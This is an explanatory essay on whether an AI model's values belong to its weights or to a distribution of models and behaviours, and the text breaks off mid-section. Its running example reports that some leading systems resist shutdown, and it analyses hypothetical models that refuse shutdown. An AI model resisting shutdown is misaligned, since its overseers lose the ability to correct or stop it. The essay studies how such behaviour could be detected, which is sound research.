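# Does a single AI model have values, or only a distribution of models and behaviours?

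## What does it mean to say that a model has values, and what could vary?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People who build or study these models often describe them in words from human psychology. They might say that a model "wants" to please its users, "values" honesty, or "is aligned", which means roughly that its values are the ones its developers intended. "Values" can mean just a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others, without implying feelings or consciousness.

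Even thin values have to belong to something, though, and "the model" is ambiguous. It can mean one particular file of numbers, whatever a company's training procedure tends to produce, or the way the program behaves when somebody talks to it. A claim can be true of one of these but not another, so it helps to know how a file of numbers produces behaviour.

### From weights to an answer

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, an example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), has 405 billion of them. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Together with the architecture (the layout of the formula), they determine what the network computes. The full list of a model's weights is its weight vector. You can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight, where two models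 are "near" each other if their points are close together.

The input to the formula is the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. That includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network returns a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after the words "so long and thanks for" the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that token to the context and runs the network again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of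 the answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, for "all the"). So the weights fix a probability for every possible answer to every possible context, and that complete rule is the model's policy. One weight vector therefore gives one policy, though in each context that policy is a probability distribution over possible answers.

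A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, but in practice some remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines, reports that sending one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Once the engineers made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In this report, "sampling" includes this effect and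 anything else that makes answers differ while the weights and the context stay the same.

None of this changes the weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

### Where the weights come from

A training run starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them. Jurafsky and Martin divide the process into four stages. Pretraining trains the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and suitable responses, and preference alignment raises the probability of responses that human or AI judges prefer. The last stage rewards correct answers in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check them. The stages after pretraining are forms of fine-tuning, further training that starts from already trained weights. Fine-tuning always produces a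 new weight vector and so, strictly, a new model.

A training recipe consists of the data, the architecture and the procedure. The same recipe can produce different models because each run also involves random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. A computer generates these from a starting number called the training seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a collection of small language models trained from the same recipes under different seeds, with nine new models at each of five sizes. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order is enough to make the results vary. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the prediction error of the finished models had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With five models per condition, the differences between these figures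 mean little. Sampling answers from a trained model also uses random numbers, which come from a separate sampling seed, so results reported "over ten seeds" may come from ten models or from ten answers by one model.

### Points and distributions

Somebody tosses a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. The best single guess at its chance of heads is 0.7, which statisticians call a point estimate. But 0.5 is still quite plausible, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in about 17% of such trials. A distribution over the coin's possible biases records how plausible each value is, which a point estimate leaves out.

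The coin example also involves a distribution over the results of tosses, which is easy to mistake for the distribution over biases. More tosses reduce uncertainty about the coin's bias but not the variation in its results, so even someone who knew the bias was exactly 0.7 could not say how the next toss would land.

A trained network resembles a point estimate. Training produces one weight vector, although very many others would have fitted the data about as well, whereas Bayesian statistics would keep a distribution over all of them (the posterior). This raises the question of whether a single model has values at all. On the point view, one particular weight vector can have values, while on the distributional view only a distribution can. The distributional view then has to specify whether it means a distribution of models or of behaviours.

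### Four things that can vary

A developer can produce other models by repeating the training run with a new seed, or by changing the weights slightly, say by rounding them to fewer digits or training for a few more steps. Some of these models are far from the original in weight space and others are close to it. Even when the weights are fixed, the context can vary, and the same context can lead to different sampled answers. Changes in context and sampling produce a distribution of one model's behaviour.

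Researchers use the word "variance" for all of these. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, note that the classical way to measure a model's variance is to retrain it with different seeds or different samples of data. They instead hold one model fixed and vary the worked examples in the prompt and the sampling. In their transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 answers a question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. These answers all come from one set of weights, so they don't show what a second training run with the same recipe would have produced.

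The kinds of variation may still be correlated. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten models of a billion weights each, varying the initial weights and the data order, and tested copies saved during training. On benchmarks where the last few copies from a single run disagreed a lot, separate runs tended to disagree a lot too (the R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). If that held for values, we could estimate how much retraining would change a model's values by comparing the last few copies from one run, without retraining it. But these were benchmark scores, and they are not enough to assume the same of something like honesty.

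### Three ways to accept shutdown 90% of the time

Suppose a developer wants a model that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that experiments suggest some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. Suppose also that, across all the models the training recipe might produce and all the contexts they might encounter, the models accept shutdown 90% of the time. At least three quite different situations are consistent with that rate.

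In case A, every model accepts with probability 0.9 in every context. In case B, every model always accepts in the same 90% of contexts and never accepts in the rest. In case C, 90% of training runs produce a model that always accepts, and 10% produce one that never does. Case A is like flipping a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, while case C is like drawing a coin from a bag of nine two-headed coins and one two-tailed coin.

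If an acceptance scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the variance of the score (its average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean. All three cases have the same total variance, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but they differ in how it divides into parts. The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into the variance *between* group averages and the average variance *within* groups. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this law to separate differences between test questions from differences between repeated answers to one question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies it twice to get three parts, for the question, its wording and the repeated run.

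The same double step works for shutdown. Let *R* be the training run, *X* the context, drawn independently of the run, and *q*(*R*, *X*) the probability that the model from run *R* accepts in context *X*. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}_X[q(R,X)]\big)+\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{Var}_X(q(R,X))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{R,X}\big[q(R,X)\,(1-q(R,X))\big]$$

where *Y* is the score. The terms measure, from left to right, how much the models' overall acceptance rates differ, how much a typical model's rate moves from one context to another, and how much chance is left when model and context are both fixed. (Variation among nearby weights would add one more term, which is zero here on the assumption that each model's close neighbours behave just as it does.)

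| Case | Training runs | Contexts | Sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The split can depend on whether we group by model or by context first. Suppose each training run in case B instead yielded a model with its own 10% of bad contexts. The formula would still assign all 0.09 to contexts, since every model's overall rate would still be 0.9. But if we grouped by context first, every context would have a rate of 0.9 across models, and we would assign all 0.09 to training runs. Both calculations are correct. The refusals now come from particular pairings of model and context, so a list of one model's bad contexts would be no use for predicting another's.

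Real measurements rarely match A, B or C exactly. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase et al., 2026) divides the variance in models' output on creative tasks by source. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and sampling for 34%. So the mix depends on the trait, and the mix for shutdown acceptance need not resemble either. The models compared were also different products, which vary much more than reruns of one recipe. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also compares different products, but it does study answers about values. It separately measures the spread across ten sampling seeds at one wording, across thirty wordings at temperature 0, and across models.

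### What testing one model would reveal

A tester usually has one model, which is enough in case A. The tester can use any context, and asking the same question 29 times gives a 95% chance of at least one refusal (0.9^29 ≈ 0.05).

In case B, repeating the question in the same context adds no information, because a tester who happens on a good context will get an acceptance every time. The tester needs 29 different contexts for the same 95% chance, and needs to draw them from the range in which the model will be used, which is the harder part. Asking only once in each of many contexts also does not distinguish A from B, because both give about 90% acceptance. Romanou and colleagues have only one answer for each wording of each question, so they cannot separate sampling from sensitivity to wording, and they report their figure for wording as an upper bound.

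In case C, the tester has a nine in ten chance of getting a model that always accepts, and the test results will correctly show that it does. Further tests of that model would not reveal that the same recipe produces a model that never accepts in one training run out of ten. Finding that out would take about 29 training runs, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report*. In case C, "90% accepting" describes only the recipe and not any model it produces, whereas in case A it describes every weight vector.

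Which of these facts is about values depends on what we think has the values. Someone who ascribes them to the weights will say that the spotless model in case C simply accepts shutdown. Someone who ascribes them to the training recipe will say that the developer has not yet secured acceptance. On other views, values depend on the pattern of behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe one such view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Some philosophers focus on the character the model presents rather than the model itself. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that the characters in a conversation have minds, while the weights hold only potential ones. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language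 Models*, likewise ties what he calls quasi-desires to the thread of a conversation.

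## Do a model's weights settle what its goals are?

On the simplest version of the point view, a model's goals are in its weights, so anyone with the weights and enough time could work out what those goals are. The weights determine the policy, but for this view to hold, the policy (or something else in the weights) must also determine the goals, and this second step raises most of the difficulties.

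### Many weight vectors, one policy

A tiny network might have one input *x*, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a number called a bias, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (a rule called ReLU). Suppose the first unit computes max(0, *x*), the second computes max(0, *x* − 1), and the output is three times the first minus twice the second. For *x* = 2, the units give 2 and 1, so the output is 4.

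If we list each unit's weight and bias and then the two output weights, the weight vector is (1, 0, 1, −1, 3, −2). If we swap the two units, along with their output weights, the vector becomes (1, −1, 1, 0, −2, 3), which is about 7.2 away from the original in weight space. The network still computes the same function, because it adds the same two numbers in the other order. But the point halfway between the two vectors gives a different function, with the value 1.5 at *x* = 2.

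A layer of ten hidden units has about 3.6 million orderings. With ReLU we can also double a unit's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, and any other positive factor works too, so infinitely many vectors compute the same function. Large language models have similar redundancies. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that the order of the attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, is also arbitrary. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) mentions continuous changes to the weights inside the heads that have no effect either. (This redundancy is one reason why statisticians class neural networks as singular models.)

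So a goal can't belong to one of these vectors and not to its equivalents. The swapped network does the same arithmetic in a different order, so it would be strange to say that it has different goals. The point view needs only a small change to account for this. It must attribute goals to a whole class of equivalent weight vectors.

### Many reward functions, one policy

Researchers often formalise a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward in the long run. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, but more than one reward function always explains the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

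A less obvious change is called potential-based reward shaping. Imagine a mouse at the start of a corridor, with a middle square and then a square with cheese, where the episode ends. It earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies later rewards by γ = 0.9. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that we can give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add differences of potential to the rewards without changing which policies are optimal. With discounting, the new reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

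$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the middle square has a potential of 10 and the other squares have 0.

| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 9 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −10 |
| Middle to cheese | 1 | −9 |

The mouse should still go straight to the cheese, even though the new rewards make it seem to love the middle square and hate cheese. From the middle, going straight there earns 1 under the original rewards and −9 under the new ones, while going back to the start first earns 0.81 or −9.19. Every option from the middle drops by exactly 10, because the mouse loses on leaving a square whatever potential it gained on entering it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change is sure to preserve the best behaviour in every environment. For example, if the mouse earned 9 for entering the middle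 and lost nothing for leaving, it would do best to walk back and forth forever.

This ambiguity may be harmless. The two reward functions favour the same behaviour in any maze we could build, so we could call them two descriptions of the same goal, much as 0 °C and 32 °F describe the same temperature.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which two reward functions lead to identical outputs during training but very different behaviour when conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour. Data from several tasks can help, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains why in general terms. But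 the weights fix what a model would do even in conditions that nobody has tried, so in this case there is a fact about which reward function fits, although testers don't know it.

### Preferences or mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, and the problem gets much worse without that assumption. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. They suppose that an observer already knows the agent's entire policy, so no further test could help. They then show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, since one possible planner ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

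In case B from the first section, the model always accepts shutdown in 90% of contexts and never does in the rest. At least four accounts fit this policy perfectly:

- The model wants to accept shutdown and makes mistakes in 10% of contexts.
- The model wants to avoid shutdown and makes mistakes in 90% of contexts.
- The model wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The model wants to do exactly what it does in each context, and never makes a mistake.

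Choosing the simplest account would not reliably identify a model's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. The "fixed rule" and "exactly what it does" accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because a programmer could build either from the policy itself with a few extra lines. Reversing a goal takes only one minus sign on the reward function and another on the planner, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original.

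They also argue, less rigorously, that the account most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify which of the agent's habits are biases and how strong they are. But a very long account can still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy. Similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, since "this list of events happens" is a short law for anyone who already has the list. This objection weakens the argument about length, but it does little to rule out the reversed goal. Simplicity might favour the right account over the reversed one by only a few bits, which is weak evidence about whether a model wants to be shut down.

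People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

Their argument concerns an observer who has only the policy. With an AI model we also have the weights, and two networks could compute the same policy by different internal steps. In a satnav, one part of the program scores routes by travel time and another searches for the route with the best score, so the code separates the reward from the planner. A defender of the point view can hope to find a similar division in a neural network.

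### Looking for goals in raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested on a small scale whether a network's weights reveal what it was trained to do. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to tell apart points from two clusters, and the clusters differed between the tasks. They then gave the networks' raw weights to a second classifier, which had to identify the task each network had learned. Both a linear and a non-linear classifier performed at chance when there were enough networks to give a reliable result.

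Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can realise the same goal. They also argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to do so only show how well a particular formal model fits a system.

However, the weights were probably enough to identify the task. Somebody could run each network on points from both tasks and see which points it classifies correctly. The weights determine the result, which would identify the right task unless one solution happens to work for both.

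Symmetry could easily explain why the classifiers failed. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by *a* and then by *b*. If one task requires the product *ab* to be 1 and another requires it to be −1, training on the first might yield (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and training on the second might yield (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs of points, so a linear classifier can't sort them, although multiplying the two weights would. A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply two numbers, but the number of weight vectors that compute the same function grows very rapidly with the number of hidden units, and a thousand examples would cover very few of them.

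Researchers who predict other properties of networks, such as accuracy, from their weights account for this. Some reorder each network's units to match a reference network. Others build classifiers that give the same answer however the units are ordered, an approach that *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) describes as the state of the art for simple networks. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) instead feed a set of inputs to each network and record how its hidden units and outputs respond. Their method beats earlier ones on several benchmarks.

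Sarangi and colleagues also prove that if a network with *q* weights uses only smooth (analytic) functions, its outputs on 2*q* + 1 suitable inputs are enough to identify the function it computes. No finite number of inputs is enough for ReLU networks, because three hidden units can make a narrow bump that falls between any given test points. So a network's weights can determine its policy even when no finite set of tests can identify it.

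The experiment therefore shows that raw weights are a poor format for this purpose, but it doesn't show that there is no fact to find. Even a successful classifier would only have identified the task a network was trained on, which is part of the network's history and might not be its goal.

### Measuring goals through behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard have other arguments, which they direct mainly at a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define it as how much better we can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function *U*, which scores outcomes. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, and they collect these in a set Π. This allows for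 agents of every level of competence. For a single decision *D* with *n* options, made after observing *S*, the score of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Predicting this move with probability 0.8 is best and gives an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

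The same calculation works for accepting or refusing shutdown, with a utility of 1 for accepting and −1 for refusing. In case A, where every model accepts with probability 0.9, each model scores 0.37. Each model in case B also scores 0.37, but it would score 0.69 for a utility function that gives higher utility to accepting in the good contexts and to refusing in the bad ones. In case C, every model scores 0.69. This includes the models that never accept, because MEG gives the same score for minimising a utility function as for maximising it.

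Rajcic and Søgaard consider a maze with no cheese, a maze with a stone in place of the mouse, and a maze where the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every behaviour is optimal in these cases, including random behaviour, so they worry that anything would count as pursuing a goal it can't influence. But MEG is zero in all three. If no choice affects the utility, the most random policy that achieves it is to choose purely by chance, which doesn't help predict behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but zero still seems the right score for a stone, because it means there is no evidence of a goal.

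Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this problem with optimal policies for a small grid world. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward function fell, but a search over other utility functions still found high scores. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward function did.

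The score for goal-directedness also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If they include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what that policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a MEG score always depends on choices such as the environment and which goals we consider. But once those choices are stated, the score is not a matter of opinion, just as people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. For interpretationists, who tie goals to successful prediction, this may be objective enough for a model to count as having goals.

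### Looking at the network at work

Other researchers look at activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes a context. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that an agent with rare rewards has to plan further ahead. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others feedback on one random token per text. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their activations. When tested on models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, it correctly ranked them by how sparse their feedback had been, with one token per text first, then ten, then every token.

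All these models started from the same weights, so their units probably kept similar roles, which avoids much of the symmetry problem. But the classifier detects how sparse the feedback was, and Xu and Rivera, who call their results preliminary, have to assume that sparsity tracks goal-directedness. The classifier also doesn't identify which goal a model has.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and the classifier got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves on the real grid were among the best moves on the reconstructed grid.

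Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks this kind of evidence, which suggests that some of the model's errors come from false beliefs about the grid rather than from a different goal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because several moves are often equally good, so some errors would count as correct moves by luck even on a wrong map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstruction did (about 87% against 83%). And changing the activations in a single layer didn't change the moves; the researchers had to change every layer at once.

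The goal came from the prompt, too. Arghal and colleagues could decode roughly where the model represented the goal square, but not whether the model wanted to reach it. In one test, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key, which the model picked up in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The reconstructed grid doesn't show whether the model wanted the key or made a mistake.

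### Would a distribution help?

Somebody who can't tell which goal a model has could keep a distribution over the candidates. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this with a posterior over reward functions. They compare answers from a model trained to avoid toxic text with answers from the original model. If θ lists how much the reward function values each feature of a text, and Δφ is the difference in features between the two answers, then the probability of preferring the trained model's answer is

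$$\sigma(\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\varphi)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability and α, which they fix in advance, says how reliably choices follow the reward. As more pairs of answers come in, the posterior narrows.

But reversing the signs of both α and θ leaves this probability unchanged. A model that wants toxic text and reliably chooses against that preference would fit the data equally well. The posterior excludes it only because the method assumes that choices tend to follow the reward, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If we gave both signs of α the same prior probability, the posterior would have two equally high peaks, and no amount of data would lower one relative to the other. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that the relative probability of two theories never changes if they always make the same predictions.

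The same problem applies to a distribution of models. Retraining can show how policies vary between runs, but each policy still fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. Pooling the models can also lose information. In case C, each model scores 0.69 for goal-directedness, but if we pooled their behaviour without recording which model did what, the score would be 0.37, the same as in case A.

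## What does Bayesian deep learning say about a single trained network?

Bayesian deep learning tries to account for all the weight vectors that fit the training data, not just the one that training produces. It treats a single trained network as only a point estimate, and an average over many networks should predict better. If good predictions come from the whole distribution of networks, perhaps values belong to that distribution too.

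### From a best guess to an average

Suppose we know that the bent coin from the first section lands heads with probability either 0.5 or 0.7, and we think the two are equally likely. That is our prior, which records how plausible each possibility is before we see any data. We then see the coin's seven heads in ten tosses. The likelihood of each possibility is the probability it gives to the data. For one particular sequence with seven heads, this is 0.5^10 ≈ 0.0010 if the probability of heads is 0.5, and 0.7^7 × 0.3^3 ≈ 0.0022 if it is 0.7. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the first possibility now has a probability of 0.31 and the second 0.69.

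The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the possibility with the highest posterior probability. Here it is 0.7, so using it alone gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads. The posterior predictive averages over both possibilities, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and gives a chance of 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64.

For a neural network, the possibilities are weight vectors *w*. If *D* is the training data, the posterior and the average prediction of an output *y* for an input *x* are

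$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w),\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it with a sample of networks.

Ordinary training roughly searches for the MAP estimate, the weights with the highest posterior density. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) writes the usual training loss as the average negative log-likelihood plus a penalty, for example on large weights. If we treat the penalty as a prior, the weights with the lowest loss are the MAP estimate. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) adds that this estimate is still not really Bayesian, because it doesn't average over the posterior.

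Networks that agree on the training data often disagree about new inputs, which is the argument for averaging their predictions. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that choosing one network ignores this disagreement and makes predictions overconfident. For example, two equally plausible networks might give the right answer to a question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A standard score is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, where lower is better. Picking a network at random gives an expected score of 1.20, while averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 and a score of 0.69. Because the negative logarithm is convex, averaging never gives a worse score than the expected score of a random pick.

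To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argued that this approximates the Bayesian average. In a small problem where they could compute that average almost exactly, an ensemble came closer to it than a standard Bayesian method did.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, say that an ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, though it gives good starting points for methods that sample from the posterior. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the original training and often predicts better than an ensemble, mostly in networks with millions of weights. Results for language models are more mixed. In one experiment they cite, sampling 218 million of a Llama 3 model's 8 billion weights made it better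 at recognising unfamiliar inputs but slightly worse at predicting English. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applied Bayesian fine-tuning to a model with 32 billion weights, and a plain deep ensemble often performed best. Sommer and Rügamer also note that running a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running an ordinary one, and that the benefits for open-ended text are still unclear.

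### Averaging two goals

Suppose a developer trains networks to walk along a corridor with a coin at its right-hand end. Half the posterior probability is on networks that seek the coin, and half on networks that head for the right-hand end. Both kinds behave perfectly in training. The developer then moves the coin to the left-hand end and starts a network three squares from each end. A coin-seeker takes three steps left, and an end-seeker three steps right.

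If we average the two policies at every square, we get a random walk that goes left or right with probability 0.5 and takes nine steps on average to reach either end. It finds the coin half the time, but only by chance. On MEG, the measure of goal-directedness from the previous section, every network in the posterior scores 0.69 per step for its own goal, while the average policy scores 0 for both goals.

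We could instead average over whole walks, by drawing one network at the start and using it for the entire walk. Half the walks would go straight to the coin and half straight to the other end. This describes a mixed population of networks, each with a single goal, so we still have nothing with both goals or a compromise between them.

The argument for averaging predictions doesn't carry over to goals. When two networks predict whether a photo shows a cat, they are estimating the same fact, so a prediction between theirs is a reasonable hedge. The goals of reaching a coin and reaching the end of a corridor don't estimate anything, unless we treat them as guesses about what the developer wanted. The posterior might then show that the training data leave the developer's intention unclear, and a sensible system might ask before moving. But this would be uncertainty about the developer's goal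 rather than a goal of the network's.

Even for predictions, averaging can fail when conditions change. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used 512 specialised processors to sample from the posterior far more accurately than usual. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles on familiar kinds of data. The averages were also good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but surprisingly bad at classifying inputs from a shifted distribution. Moving the coin is a shift of this kind, so an ensemble might be more useful for signalling a shift, when its members disagree, than as an agent.

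### What the posterior is uncertain about

Wilson and Izmailov point out that a Bayesian average assumes that one hypothesis is correct. We average only because we don't know which one, and with enough data the posterior collapses onto a single hypothesis. The spread of the posterior therefore represents ignorance about which weights describe the data correctly. A developer can still know which weights are on the company's servers, because anyone with access can read them.

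The developer may still not know what those weights do in a new situation. In the corridor, someone who knows only the training results should give a network a 50% chance of being a coin-seeker. After one test with the coin on the left, this probability becomes 0 or 1. The test doesn't change the network, so the 50% can't have been one of its properties. In Case C from the first section, one test is also enough to tell an always-accepting model from a never-accepting one.

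This supports the most natural objection to a distributional view based on models, which is that developers deploy one network. The other models that training could have produced neither help nor harm the users of an always-accepting model.

The best reply is that low training loss can't show that this network, rather than the whole set of networks that fit the data, has a particular goal, because every network in the set has low loss. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. One algorithm that fits the training data perfectly checks whether the brackets nest properly, and another checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two disagree about strings like "())(", so a perfect training score doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned.

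But the reply only limits what we can conclude from training. Somebody could still give the network "())(" and see what it does, or inspect its weights. A particular network has the algorithm, even though the evidence from training concerns a set of networks. The same distinction applies to goals, and it doesn't refute the point view.

### Does training sample from the posterior?

Someone who attributes values to a distribution of models has to say which distribution they mean. One is the distribution of networks that a training recipe produces under different seeds. Another is the Bayesian posterior. A third is a local posterior, restricted to the neighbourhood of one trained weight vector. The first two would be the same if training were equivalent to sampling from the posterior.

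Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopping once it classified all of them correctly. They did this a million times and recorded how each trained network labelled another 100 images. Two networks counted as the same function if all 100 labels matched, which allows about 10^30 functions.

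The ideal Bayesian sample would come from drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that classify every training image correctly. That would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The SGD and Bayesian samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Bayesian one. The two methods usually gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions occupy far more of weight space, not because of anything special about SGD.

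The agreement is striking given how many functions were possible. But a factor of ten matters when the question is whether 1% or 10% of training runs produce a model that never accepts shutdown. The 100 test images also came from the same source as the training images, whereas coin-seekers and end-seekers differ only on inputs unlike those in training. And the tasks had only two possible answers, which makes them much simpler than a language model's.

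Mingard and colleagues themselves found smaller differences that depended on the training method and its settings. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) had earlier found that SGD with a constant step size eventually keeps moving around near an optimum, and that how closely the resulting distribution matches the posterior depends on how the researcher tunes SGD. Wang and Murfet say the correspondence, which their own method relies on, "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

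### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues found a problem with the posterior itself. They introduced a temperature *T* and replaced the posterior with

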